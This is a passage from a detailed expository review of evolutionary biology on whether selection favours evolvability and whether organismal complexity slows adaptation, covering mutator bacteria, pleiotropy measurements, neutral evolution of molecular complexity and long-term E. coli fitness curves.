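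The filtered genomes reached an average fitness of about 0.89, compared with an expected 0.67 for the peak of an ordinary landscape with independent genes. Altenberg calculated that finding such a high peak by generating ordinary landscapes at random would take more than two million attempts, whereas growing one took about 3,000 fitness tests. In 77 per cent of 304 landscapes, he climbed from 250 other starting points and found no peak fitter than the one the grown genome had reached.

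Most of the improvement came from adding genes, and little came from mutating existing ones. In this model, a genome of 20 genes has only 20 possible single mutations, but a new gene can affect any of about two billion combinations of the 31 components. The catastrophe on Kauffman's landscapes therefore need not apply to a genome that grew under selection, even if its genes interact.

The result depends on a steady supply of new genes that affect few components. In the simulation, one new gene in 31 affected only one component, regardless of what the existing genes did. But a real duplicate starts with the same effects as its parent, so a copy of a gene with widespread effects is likely to disrupt many traits. Altenberg (1995), in *Genome Growth and the Evolution of the Genotype-Phenotype Map*, argues that this resemblance can also help, because genes that produce useful duplicates should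 multiply within the genome if their copies tend to inherit that property.

### Parts that become necessary without helping

An organism may come to need a part that never improved it. In 1999 the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus proposed constructive neutral evolution, in which complexity grows without any advantage. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. An organism happens to have spare capacity, such as a duplicate gene, that makes certain damaging mutations harmless. Genetic drift can then spread one of these mutations. From then on the organism needs the capacity that used to be spare, and selection removes mutations that disable it. Reversing the process becomes harder as more mutations that depend on this capacity accumulate, because several would have to be undone. Subfunctionalization by drift is the simplest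 example.

The best-known case is a pump that controls acidity inside cells. The pump contains a ring made of two kinds of protein in most species but three in fungi. Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, investigated how fungi acquired the third. They compared 139 modern ring proteins to infer the ancient sequences, then made the ancient genes and put them into yeast.

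The ancestor of two of the fungal proteins could replace either or both of them. University of Chicago's *Scientists use ‘molecular time travel’ to recreate evolution of complexity* describes a ring with six positions, five of which the ancestral protein could fill. (Later imaging found more than six, but this does not affect the argument.) After the gene duplicated, each copy lost the ability to fit next to some of its neighbours, so it could no longer fill all five positions. Adding one historical mutation from each lineage to the ancestral protein was enough to make both copies necessary. Fungi ended up with a more complicated ring that did the same job.

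*Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identifies at least eight other duplications that resemble the fungal one, so similar changes may have happened repeatedly. This repetition would be expected if the mutations involved are common and harmless, but also if the three-protein ring has some advantage. Doolittle (2012), in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, concedes that nobody can rule out a subtle benefit but argues that neutrality is still the most reasonable default.

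The neutral explanation is a safer default if the fungal ancestor lived in small populations, but its population size is unknown. An extra essential gene, like Lynch's duplicated switches, is slightly harmful because mutations can damage it. If 500 of its DNA letters matter and copying gets one letter in a billion wrong, drift outweighs this disadvantage only in populations smaller than about two million, and many microbes have larger populations.

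Removing a part from a living organism cannot show whether the part was originally an improvement, because Altenberg's model and constructive neutral evolution both predict the same result. Yeast without one of the three ring proteins grows badly, as both predict. Researchers have to compare the organism with its simpler ancestor, as Finnigan and colleagues did, and even then a laboratory growth test could easily miss an advantage of one part in 10,000.

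A part that arose neutrally may still become useful. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that the ribosome, which builds proteins, may have begun as RNA alone. Proteins that happened to stick to it could have compensated for defects in the RNA and so become necessary. With these proteins in place, selection could later have made the ribosome much more efficient.

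## Whether natural selection can favor evolvability

Modular development and spare genes can make a lineage easier to improve, but the improvements may come thousands of generations later. Biologists disagree about whether selection favors these features because they help later evolution or lineages acquire them for other reasons.

### The case for selection

Richard Dawkins argued in 1989 that selection can favor evolvability, based on his experience with biomorphs, figures grown by a computer program. When he changed the program's rules of growth, for example to let a figure repeat its body in segments, a huge range of new shapes became possible. Dawkins suggested that the first segmented animals may have survived no better than their neighbors, but that their descendants could diversify in more ways. Lineages with better ways of developing would then gradually fill the world. Turney (1999),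 in *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, quotes a later book in which Dawkins calls this "a kind of high-level analogy of Darwinian selection".

In 1998 Kirschner and Gerhart pointed out that very different animals build their bodies with largely the same core processes, such as those that shape cells and carry signals between them. Animals have diversified mainly by changing when and where they use these processes. Many of the processes adjust to conditions around them. Growing nerves, for example, send out more branches than the body needs, and only those that reach a target survive, so a longer leg doesn't need a new plan for its nerves. Kirschner and Gerhart argued that selection favoured such processes because they make an individual's development robust, and that the same processes also made lineages more evolvable. They thought selection might have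 favoured evolvability more directly in lineages that diversified repeatedly.

Turney built a simulation in which evolvability has no effect on an individual's own fitness. Each of 2,000 individuals has 50 trait bits, and its fitness depends only on how many of those bits match a target. Each trait bit has a partner bit that either lets it mutate or locks it. About a tenth of the target changes after every 8,000 births. The share of trait bits free to mutate rises from half at the start to about 95 per cent after five million births. Unlocked bits can change to match the new target, and descendants inherit the partner bits that keep them unlocked.

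The result depends on how often the target changes. Locked bits are better if it changes too rarely, because they protect correct traits from mutation, and populations have no time to benefit from being evolvable if it changes too often. Turney also prevented recombination, the reshuffling of genes between parents, from separating a trait bit from its partner. An unlocked partner therefore always spread with the improvement it made possible, which sexual reproduction does not guarantee in real organisms.

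### The objection that selection has no foresight

Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy (2006) and Michael Lynch (2007) warned against assuming that a feature evolved because it makes later evolution easier. Selection cannot favor a feature because a lineage will need it later, and individuals compete in every generation, whereas lineages replace one another much more slowly.

Suppose a gene variant lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent but would help a population survive a change in climate that comes once every 10,000 generations. If half of a large population has the variant at the start, only about one individual in 22,000 has it when the climate changes. If the variant doesn't affect fitness before then, drift determines whether the population still has it.

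*Wanted* (2026) answers the objection that selection for evolvability would require foresight by treating mutation as a kind of biological noise that produces both helpful and harmful variants. Selection can favour more noise when the helpful variants outweigh the harmful ones, and less when they do not, without anticipating future needs. In the simulation of development in *Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model* (Draghi and Wagner, 2008), selection in a changing environment favoured the pattern of gene effects that maximised evolvability. These arguments show that selection for evolvability is possible in principle, but not how strong it is in real populations.

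How strongly natural selection favors evolvability depends on how evolvability increases. It may increase as a by-product of selection for something else. A variant that promotes helpful mutations may instead hitchhike, spreading because descendants inherit it along with one of those mutations. More evolvable lineages may also outlast and replace less evolvable ones.

Evolvability can arise as a by-product of selection for other traits, which requires no foresight. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers selected strongly for a yellow fluorescent protein, then began selecting for a new colour. Strong selection had produced proteins that folded better and tolerated more mutations, so they evolved the new colour faster. The review discusses this as an example of selection for evolvability, but better folding probably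 also helped the proteins glow yellow, which would be enough for selection to favour it.

### How a mutator gene hitchhikes

Biologists understand hitchhiking best in mutator strains. In 1988 Richard Lenski began the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) with 12 populations of *E. coli* founded from a single ancestral strain. By 50,000 generations, six had become mutators, with mutation rates roughly 100 times the ancestor's. Sniegowski (2017), in lecture slides, dates three of these changes to generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. The mutations responsible disabled genes for repairing DNA or for removing chemicals that damage it.

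According to the LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates*, the ancestor has about 0.0005 new mutations per genome in each generation and a mutator has about 0.05, so 95 per cent of a mutator's offspring have none. The extra harmful mutations lower a mutator's fitness by about 1 per cent. Selection removes most mutators, but new ones keep arising because disabling any one of about a dozen genes produces a mutator. As a result, mutators make up roughly 0.05 per cent of the population.

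Each mutator is about 100 times as likely as an ordinary cell to produce the next helpful mutation that takes over. Together, mutators produce about 5 per cent of these winning mutations. The bacteria reproduce without sex, so a winning mutation that arises in a mutator carries the mutator gene through the whole population. After 14 takeovers, the chance that at least one started in a mutator is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51 per cent. Mutators are then hard to displace, because once they make up half the population, the odds are 100 to 1 that the next winning mutation will also come from a mutator.

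A mutator can take over a population because of a single beneficial mutation, even if its high mutation rate later does harm. University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution* says that adaptation adjusts the mutation rate "indirectly and haphazardly". *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* reports that a high enough mutation rate hinders adaptation. In one of Lenski's populations, two lineages independently halved their mutation rate as improvement slowed. This removed about half of the fitness reduction caused by the high rate, but they still had about 50 times as many new mutations as the ancestor.

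Sex weakens hitchhiking by separating the mutator gene from the helpful mutations it causes. If the two are on different chromosomes, an offspring that inherits the helpful mutation has only a 50 per cent chance of also inheriting the mutator gene. After ten generations, only about one in 1,000 copies of the helpful mutation is still with the mutator gene. A helpful mutation that raises fitness by 5 per cent would therefore increase the number of copies of the mutator gene by only about 10 per cent in total. Sex also separates mutators from the harmful mutations they cause, but harmful mutations are so much more common than helpful ones that selection usually still favours a lower mutation rate.

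Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, tested how sex affects mutators. In diploid cells, which have two sets of chromosomes, mutators increased in every asexual population, almost taking over some within 150 generations, and declined in every matching sexual population. But they also declined in asexual populations of haploid cells, which have one set, and the researchers found that the mutator's immediate disadvantage was enough to explain its decline. In later slides, Sniegowski (2017) notes that the sexual yeast passed through a haploid phase, which could have exposed harmful mutations that a second gene copy would otherwise mask.

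*Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria* notes that mutators depend on bacteria not exchanging genes and on very helpful mutations being available. Bacteria often meet both conditions while adapting to a host or to antibiotic treatment. Mutator hitchhiking therefore explains evolvability much better in bacterial infections than in animals.

### When a less fit lineage wins

Lineages with the same mutation rate can differ in evolvability if one has better mutations available. Woods, Barrick and colleagues described such a case in one of Lenski's populations in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* (2011). They revived bacteria frozen at generation 500 and chose two clones with mutations that later took over and two whose lineages died out. The eventual winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had persisted,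 the winners would have disappeared within about 350 generations.

To test whether the winners had just been lucky, the researchers started ten new populations from each of the four clones and evolved them for 883 generations. After the first helpful mutation spread, the winners' descendants were still about 4.5 per cent behind. By the end they were about 2.1 per cent ahead on average, although some could not beat every descendant of the losers. The researchers sequenced the genomes of four descendants of each type and found 16 new mutations among the winners' descendants and 15 among the losers', so the winners had not succeeded by mutating faster.

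Epistasis explains part of the difference. Winners and losers had different mutations in *topA*, a gene that affects how DNA coils. A mutation in another gene, *spoT*, raises fitness by about 9 per cent in the ancestor and by about as much in bacteria with the winners' version of *topA*, but it has little or no effect in bacteria with the losers' version. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 new populations descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers.

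The losers had improved faster early on but closed off a useful route to further improvement, like the three-gene bacterium that took the larger first step to Abc, so the winners needed no special machinery for producing improvements. Woods and colleagues chose the clones knowing which lineage would win, so the experiment does not show how often evolvability determines which lineage wins. Michael Desai, who studies evolution in microbes, raised the same question in The Scientist's *Evolvability, observed*.

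In *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, Ferrare and Good (2024) calculated when selection should favour a variant that makes later mutations more useful. When helpful mutations are rare, they spread one at a time, and such a variant gains only a small advantage. In a large asexual population, many helpful mutations spread at once and compete. A lineage then needs several more of them to win, so a small advantage in each one compounds.

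Suppose helpful mutations raise fitness by 1 per cent and arise once in 100,000 births, in a population of 100 million. According to an approximate formula, a variant with no immediate effect that raises the benefit of later helpful mutations to 1.2 per cent would be over 20 times as likely as a neutral mutation to take over the population. If mutations spread one at a time, it would be only about 1.2 times as likely. In large populations, selection can favour a variant that initially lowers fitness by more than a typical helpful mutation raises it.

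However, only a lineage's next few mutations matter, because after those it has usually either taken over the population or died out. Selection favours even a mutation that ends all further improvement if its immediate benefit is more than about 40 per cent of the fittest individuals' lead over the average. If that lead is 5 per cent, a benefit of just over 2 per cent is enough.

Ferrare and Good's model assumes a constant environment and no sex. Recombination would weaken selection for evolvability except between genes that are close together. This selection also requires suitable variants to arise. Andreas Wagner (2023), in *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*, found that a small fraction of mutations make later ones more likely to be beneficial.

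### Selection among lineages

Selection can act on evolvability if lineages differ in it, die out often, and leave room for others to spread. Barnett, Meister and Rainey created these conditions in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* (*Experimental evolution of evolvability*, 2025). In an unshaken tube, cells that make large amounts of cellulose form a mat at the surface. The mat then favours mutants that have stopped making cellulose. If one of those mutants is used to start a new tube, its descendants use up the oxygen below the surface, which favours new mutants that make cellulose and can grow at the top.

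The researchers set up four groups of eight lineages. Each lineage had to switch back and forth by mutation between making cellulose and not making it, with six days to stop and three days to start again. Every round began with a single colony, so a lineage could not keep both types in reserve. If a lineage failed to produce the required type, a surviving lineage from the same group replaced it.

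One group died out at the 48th switch. Two groups became mutators, with mutation rates at least 300 times higher across the genome. In the remaining group, the researchers identified 548 mutations in 84 genes during 80 switches. Early on, the lineages switched through mutations in many genes, and about 26 per cent of the lineages died out at each switch. Later, most mutations were in a single gene that helps control cellulose production, and many of these added or removed copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence.

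Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so one extra copy of a seven-letter stretch scrambles the rest of the gene and disables it. Removing that copy, or adding two more, makes the gene work again. Extra copies also make DNA replication more likely to slip and change the number again. With five extra copies, the rate of such mutations in this gene was over 10,000 times the ancestor's, but the mutation rate elsewhere had not risen. The share of lineages that died out at each switch fell to about 10 per cent.

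Before the repeats expanded, a series of mutations had increased the gene's activity thirtyfold. Selection needed no foresight to favour these mutations, because they produced the type that cells needed at the time. Higher activity also made copying slips more common, so the slip rate had tripled before the final lineage gained its first extra copy. A mutation can therefore help its carrier immediately and also make the lineage more evolvable, whereas sceptics usually assume that evolvability has no immediate benefit.

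When the researchers reduced the population size thirtyfold and allowed only one day per switch, lineages that had removed their extra copy died out at the next switch. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. In the main experiment, fast switching also left time for other improvements. When a change in the repeats stopped cellulose production, the lineage gained another mutation 21 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for other ways of switching. Some of these mutations raised fitness.

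*Synthetic Approaches* describes the experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. The experiment does show that selection among lineages can build an evolvable gene, but Barnett and colleagues call their conditions contrived, and only one group in four evolved the rapid local switch. Disease-causing bacteria have similar repeats in genes that affect their encounters with the immune system. New infections often start from few cells, so selection among lineages may be strong in these bacteria. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025) reports that another genetic switch, which depends on the gene *mutL*, evolved in a related experiment.

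### Evolution as learning

The bacterial switch helps a lineage return to either of two states its ancestors have already been in. Preparing for conditions the lineage has never encountered is harder. The computer scientist Richard Watson and colleagues compare this to the difference between memorising examples and learning a general rule from them.

In simulations by Watson and colleagues, genes influence one another's activity as an embryo develops. If selection repeatedly favours two traits together, a mutation that strengthens the link between their genes can help immediately by making the combination more reliable. The link remains when the environment changes, and it makes some combinations of traits more likely than others to appear in later mutants. Watson and colleagues showed that selection changes these links in the same way a simple learning rule changes the connections in a neural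 network.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, tested whether development could learn a general rule. They combined four body parts, each with two working versions, into 16 insect-like designs and selected for only three of them, one after another. They then examined which designs the evolved gene network tended to produce without further selection.

| Conditions | Designs that the network tended to produce |
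|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | One compromise that matches none of the three targets |
| Target changes every 4 million generations | The first target only |
| Target changes every 40,000 generations | All three targets and three new designs |
| Target changes every 20,000 generations, with a cost for each connection | The full set of designs |

Without a penalty for each connection, the network at first became better at producing designs it had not encountered, then worse as it specialised in the three targets, a problem known in machine learning as overfitting. Adding random noise to the targets or penalising strong connections reduced overfitting but did not produce the full set of designs. When the penalty for each connection was too high, the network learned nothing. The best result therefore needs a suitable penalty per connection, and in large animals the penalty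 for the DNA in a gene switch is probably too small.

Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, applied the idea to rugged landscapes with 100 traits. When each gene controlled one trait, populations got stuck on local peaks and never reached the best design in 1,000 attempts. With a highly evolved gene network, they reached it from all 1,000 random starting points. On these landscapes, even mediocre peaks satisfy many of the same constraints as the best ones. A network that has evolved on many such peaks tends to produce trait combinations that satisfy those constraints, so later mutations are more likely to lead to a high peak.

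Past selection could help a population escape Kauffman's catastrophe by preparing it for later adaptation, but only if fitness peaks have features in common. On a fully random landscape, the location of one peak is unrelated to the location of any other, so past selection cannot prepare a population to reach the next one. Past selection should also fail to help if a new environment favors traits unrelated to those favored before.

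Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) observed a similar limit in self-replicating computer programs in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*. The programs evolved higher mutation rates, and the variants their mutations tended to produce also changed. This second change helped them adapt quickly to environments they had encountered before, but in entirely new environments the higher mutation rates helped instead.

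## Measured pleiotropy and tests of the cost of complexity

Orr derived the cost of complexity by assuming that every mutation affects every trait. Biologists had little evidence on this until the 2000s, when they began to measure dozens or hundreds of traits in thousands of mutants.

Complex organisms might still adapt more slowly even if each mutation affects only a few traits. Welch and Waxman found that dropping the assumption that every mutation affects every trait reduces the cost of complexity only to a limited extent. Biologists therefore need to know how fast organisms of different complexity adapt, as well as how many traits their mutations affect.

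### How many traits a mutation affects

One way to measure pleiotropy is to cross two strains and find stretches of DNA whose inheritance matches differences in particular traits. In 2008 Günter Wagner, Jane Kenney-Hunt and colleagues did this with about 1,000 mice descended from a strain bred for large size and one bred for small size. They measured 70 skeletal traits and found 120 stretches of DNA that influenced them. The median stretch affected six traits, and the most pleiotropic affected 30.

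Researchers can also disable genes one at a time and see what changes. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang 2023) reviews several collections of such experiments, which Zhang analysed with Zhi Wang and Ben-Yang Liao in 2010. The table combines their results with those of the mouse cross and a large analysis of human genetic studies.

| Organism and method | Traits examined | Median number affected | Share of traits |
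|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, DNA stretches found by crossing | 70 skeletal traits | 6 | 8.6% |
| Mouse, disabled genes | 308 traits of body form and function | 6 | 2% |
| Nematode, silenced genes | 44 traits of the early embryo | 4 | 9% |
| Yeast, deleted genes | 279 traits of cell shape | 7 | 2.5% |
| Yeast, deleted genes | Growth in 22 environments | 2 | 9% |
| Yeast, published gene functions | 120 functions | 1 | 1% |
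| Human, genes linked to traits | 558 traits | 5 | 0.9% |

In every data set, most genes affected few traits, while a few affected many. Wang and colleagues also found that genes and traits formed clusters, with far more links inside each cluster than chance would produce, as expected if organisms are modular.

Deleting a whole gene usually does more than a natural mutation, which may alter only one of the gene's functions. *The Rate and Effects of Spontaneous Mutation on Fitness Traits* examines mutations that arose naturally in a social amoeba. Among eight components of fitness, such as growth and spore production, only 3 of the 28 pairs changed together more than chance would explain. Two of those 3 pairs overlap by definition, since the total number of spores depends on the number per fruiting body. The results matched simulations in which mutations changed each component independently.

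None of these studies shows whether mutations affect more traits in more complex organisms. Researchers happened to measure 279 traits in yeast cells and 308 in mice, but these counts don't measure how complex each organism is.

### Effects that the counts miss

A mutation may change many traits by too little for an experiment to detect. In *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012), William Hill and Xu-Sheng Zhang modelled mutations that affected every trait by varying amounts, and obtained results similar to the experimental ones.

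Suppose two yeast genes each affect all 279 traits, and each gene's effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. An experiment detects only effects larger than 3 units. If the first gene's effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 units, the experiment will detect about 13 of them. If the second gene's have a standard deviation of 3 units, it will detect about 89. The second gene will appear to affect about seven times as many traits, although both affect all of them.

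Zhang replies that universal pleiotropy is not a scientific hypothesis, because its defenders can always blame a missing effect on weak measurements. Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, agree that nobody can test the strictest version. All genes draw on the same supply of raw materials in the cell, so any mutation might change every trait by a trivial amount. But Paaby and Rockman argue that biologists can test a weaker version, in which mutations usually affect many traits by varying amounts.

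Some indirect evidence supports the weaker version. Paaby and Rockman cite estimates that about a tenth of all mutations affect any given trait, based on how quickly mutations add variation to a single trait. If so, the average mutation affects about a tenth of all traits, possibly hundreds in a large animal. *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation* also infers high pleiotropy from the very large number of DNA variants that influence each trait.

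Selection can act on effects that almost no experiment could detect. Zhang calculates that if a 1 per cent change in a trait alters fitness by 0.1 per cent, selection in a population with an effective size of a million can act on a change of only 0.001 per cent in that trait.

*Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* describes the dispute as being about whether small effects matter. In Fisher's model, the harm from a mutation's side effects depends on the sum of their squares, so small effects matter only if there are enough of them. If a mutation has six detected effects of size 1 and 1,000 undetected effects of size 0.02, the undetected ones add only about 7 per cent to the sum. At size 0.1, they outweigh the detected ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that few mutations have large effects on most traits, but they cannot rule out substantial harm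 from many small effects combined.

The yeast experiments also left out 1,105 essential genes, which the cell cannot live without. Paaby and Rockman argue that deleting such a gene affects every trait, since a dead cell differs from a living one in every respect. When they added these genes and those with no detected effect, most genes appeared to affect either very few traits or all of them. But a milder mutation in an essential gene may affect only some of its functions. Some sticklebacks, for example, lost their pelvic spines through changes to an essential gene that left its other functions intact.

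Biologists also have no natural unit for counting traits. The lengths of a person's left and right arms could count as one trait or two. Two teams analysed the same nematode experiment. One counted 4.6 defects per gene and called pleiotropy low, while the other counted seven and called it extensive. The yeast growth study counted only differences between environments, so a mutant that grew equally slowly everywhere scored zero.

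A gene's effects can also depend on the rest of the genome. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* reports the effects of deleting 100 regulatory genes in each of two yeast strains. About 85 per cent of the side effects on other genes' activity differed between the strains. Evolution can evidently change many of these side effects quickly, so even an accurate count of them in one strain would not measure a permanent burden.

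### When pleiotropic mutations are larger

The cost of complexity depends on the size of a mutation's effects as well as their number. Biologists measure the total size T of a mutation by squaring its effect on each trait, adding the squares and taking the square root. They then describe how total size changes with the number of affected traits, n, by

T = a·n^b

where a is the size of a mutation that affects one trait. If b is 0, as Orr assumed, total size is the same however many traits a mutation affects. If b is 0.5, the typical effect on each trait stays the same. If b is above 0.5, mutations that affect more traits also have a larger effect on each one.

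Replacing r with T in Orr's formula makes the speed of adaptation proportional to

n^(2b−1) × M(x), where x = a·n^(b+0.5) / 2z

As before, z is the distance from the optimum, and M(x) falls from one half toward zero as x rises. When b is above 0.5, the first factor grows with n because larger mutations can bring larger improvements, while the second shrinks because larger mutations with more side effects are less likely to help. Adaptation is therefore fastest at an intermediate level of pleiotropy.

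The table gives speeds relative to those at ten traits, for a population at distance 1 from the optimum and an a of 0.005.

| Traits affected by each mutation | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.60 | b = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.006 |

Wang and colleagues estimated b at 0.60 for yeast cell shape, and in 2017 Léa Frachon and colleagues estimated 0.72 for the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. In the mouse cross, total effect size rose roughly in proportion to the number of traits, which would put b near 1. Frachon and colleagues also found the strongest signs of positive selection among variants with intermediate pleiotropy. Zhang concludes that complexity slows adaptation much less than Orr calculated and may even speed it up.

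The table supports that conclusion only over a limited range. When b is above 0.5, adaptation is somewhat faster at 30 traits than at ten, but at 300 traits it is slower than when b is 0.5. The best number of traits also depends on a. If mutations were ten times as large, the best number when b is 0.60 would fall from about 30 to about four.

The high value of b in mice may have a simpler explanation. Hermisson and McGregor (2008), in *Pleiotropic scaling and QTL data*, point out that the stretches of DNA in the mouse study were long enough to contain several mutations. Suppose b is really 0.5, and two neighbouring mutations each affect 20 traits, 12 of which they share. Together they affect 28 traits, but if they change the shared traits in the same direction, their combined size is about 50 per cent larger than that of a single mutation affecting 28 traits. Overlaps like this would make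 b look larger than it is.

Wagner and colleagues replied that the four most pleiotropic stretches would each have to contain two mutations affecting about 19 traits on average, which is unlikely given the low pleiotropy of the other stretches. But they accepted 0.5 as a reasonable value for b.

The yeast estimate avoids this problem because experimenters deleted one gene at a time, but undetected effects could still inflate the estimate. In the example of two yeast genes that each affect 279 traits, the second gene appears to affect seven times as many traits as the first, and the total size of its detected effects is about 3.5 times as large. These figures imply a b of about 0.65, close to the published values, even though the two genes are equally pleiotropic.

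Even a reliable estimate of b would describe only differences between mutations within one species. Finding that yeast mutations that affect 30 traits have larger effects on each trait than those that affect three would not show that mouse mutations have larger effects than yeast mutations. Comparing simple and complex organisms requires data from several species.

### Harmful mutations in mammals, birds and insects

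Fisher's model predicts that mutations do more harm in complex organisms if their effect on each trait doesn't shrink as traits are added. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*, by Meixi Lin and colleagues (2026), tests this with DNA from wild populations of 11 animal species and subspecies, including humans, mice, whales, wolves, flycatchers, bees, mosquitoes and fruit flies.

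Because selection keeps harmful variants rare, Lin and colleagues compared the frequencies of protein-altering and silent variants, after allowing for past changes in population size. They estimated that 22 to 47 per cent of protein-altering mutations are strongly harmful in mammals, compared with at most 5.4 per cent in insects and birds. The average mutation lowers fitness by about 1.4 per cent in humans and 0.014 per cent in fruit flies.

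The method might have missed strongly harmful mutations in very large populations, so the researchers simulated a population as large as the fruit fly's but with human mutation effects. They recovered the correct average, which suggests that the contrast between humans and flies is real.

It is much less clear whether complexity causes this contrast. Mammals have more cell types than insects, and mutations were more harmful on average in species with larger bodies or genomes. But these relationships were not statistically significant among mammals alone, and nobody can yet explain why wolves had the highest estimates. Birds are also hard to fit into the pattern, since they are not obviously much simpler than mammals.

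When the researchers fitted Fisher's model to the data, they found that mammalian mutations had larger effects but affected fewer traits than mutations in insects and birds. This is the opposite of what we would expect if greater pleiotropy made mammalian mutations more harmful. The estimates of effect size and number of traits may not be reliable separately, because a change in one can partly offset a change in the other when the model is fitted.

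Population size is another possible cause. Mammals usually have smaller populations than insects, and drift keeps small populations farther from their optimum. In Fisher's model, mutations are then more often strongly harmful. Selection is also worse at maintaining stable proteins in small populations, and unstable proteins are easier to disrupt. Population size can also bias the estimates. The method estimates a mutation's harm multiplied by population size, so researchers who underestimate the population will overestimate the harm.

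But population size cannot fully explain the differences in how harmful mutations are either. Mice and pied flycatchers have similar long-term population sizes (roughly 208,000 and 247,000), yet the average mutation is about 19 times as harmful in mice. The correlation between population size and average harm across all 11 animals was also no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing nine characteristics.

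Even if complexity makes mutations more harmful, complex animals need not adapt more slowly. Suppose 4,000 of every 10,000 new mutations are strongly harmful in one species and 500 in another, but ten are helpful in each. Selection soon removes the strongly harmful ones. If the two species reproduce sexually, have equally large populations and gain equally from helpful mutations, they will adapt at about the same speed.

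More harmful mutations can even go together with more helpful ones. A population far from its optimum has more room for improvement. In the fitted model, species with smaller populations had a larger share of helpful mutations. Researchers therefore have to measure adaptation itself to test Orr's claim.

### Rates of adaptation between species and within genomes

*Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (Yıldırım and James, 2026) estimated rates of adaptation in house mice, fruit flies and wild yeast by comparing each species with its close relatives. The rate was the estimated number of protein changes that selection had favoured, relative to the number of neutral changes. It was lower in mice and flies than in yeast, as Orr's theory predicts.

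With only three species, yeast would have the highest rate one time in three by chance. Yeast also has the largest population, which could produce the pattern without any cost of complexity. Yıldırım and James use effective population sizes of about 580,000 for mice, 1.4 million for flies and 9.4 million for yeast. A larger population produces more helpful mutations each generation, while the rate of neutral change does not depend on population size. If helpful mutations were equally common and valuable in mice and yeast, and did not interfere with one another, the measured rate would be about 16 times as high in yeast.

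Another approach is to measure the heritable variation available to selection in a population, which is Houle's measure of evolvability. In *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species*, Zijmers, Abson and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,852 estimates of this variation from 172 plant and animal species. Plants had substantially more of it than animals, but the researchers found little evidence that genome size or population size explained the differences. Their estimates were too uncertain to rule out such effects, and they did not compare species by number of traits under selection.

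Comparing genes within one genome largely avoids the problem of population size. Yıldırım and James used DNA variation and thousands of gene characteristics to estimate each gene's selective constraint, which is how strongly selection acts against changes to it. Highly constrained genes tended to be more active and to have more connections with other genes. In *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025) link the same characteristics to high pleiotropy in humans and mice.

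When the researchers divided each genome into 10 or 15 classes by constraint, genes with intermediate constraint adapted fastest in all three species. With four classes the pattern was less consistent, and in yeast the three less constrained classes had similar rates. They found no sign of helpful mutations in the most constrained of the four classes.

Sorting genes by constraint could have produced part of this result, because some of the characteristics used for sorting measured how much a gene had changed during evolution. A gene with many helpful changes might therefore look less constrained. When the researchers removed those characteristics, most genes stayed in the same classes.

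The pattern resembles the prediction for a b above 0.5, but it could arise even if mutations that affect more traits weren't larger. Changes to a weakly constrained gene may matter too little to bring much benefit, while most changes to a highly constrained gene do harm. A gene can also be highly constrained because it does one vital job, so constraint is only a rough measure of pleiotropy. Even if genes with intermediate pleiotropy adapt fastest, an organism that gains more such genes may still take longer to improve as a whole, because it has more traits to bring to their optimum.

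## Whether improvement slows in long experiments and in the fossil record

Living species differ in many ways besides complexity, so biologists also test whether complexity hinders improvement by following lineages through time. If the effect is strong, improvement should eventually stall, or complexity should level off. Laboratory experiments can show whether improvement stalls over tens of thousands of generations, and fossils show how complexity has changed over hundreds of millions of years.

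### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

In Lenski's long-term experiment, *E. coli* populations always live in the same glucose medium. Each day the researchers move 1 per cent of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist in the late 1990s might have expected the populations to reach optimal fitness within a few thousand generations.

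They kept improving for far longer. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. One levels off at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. The other is a power law, which rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling:

fitness = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Here t is the number of generations. Once t is large, each tenfold increase in it multiplies fitness by about 1.24.

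| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

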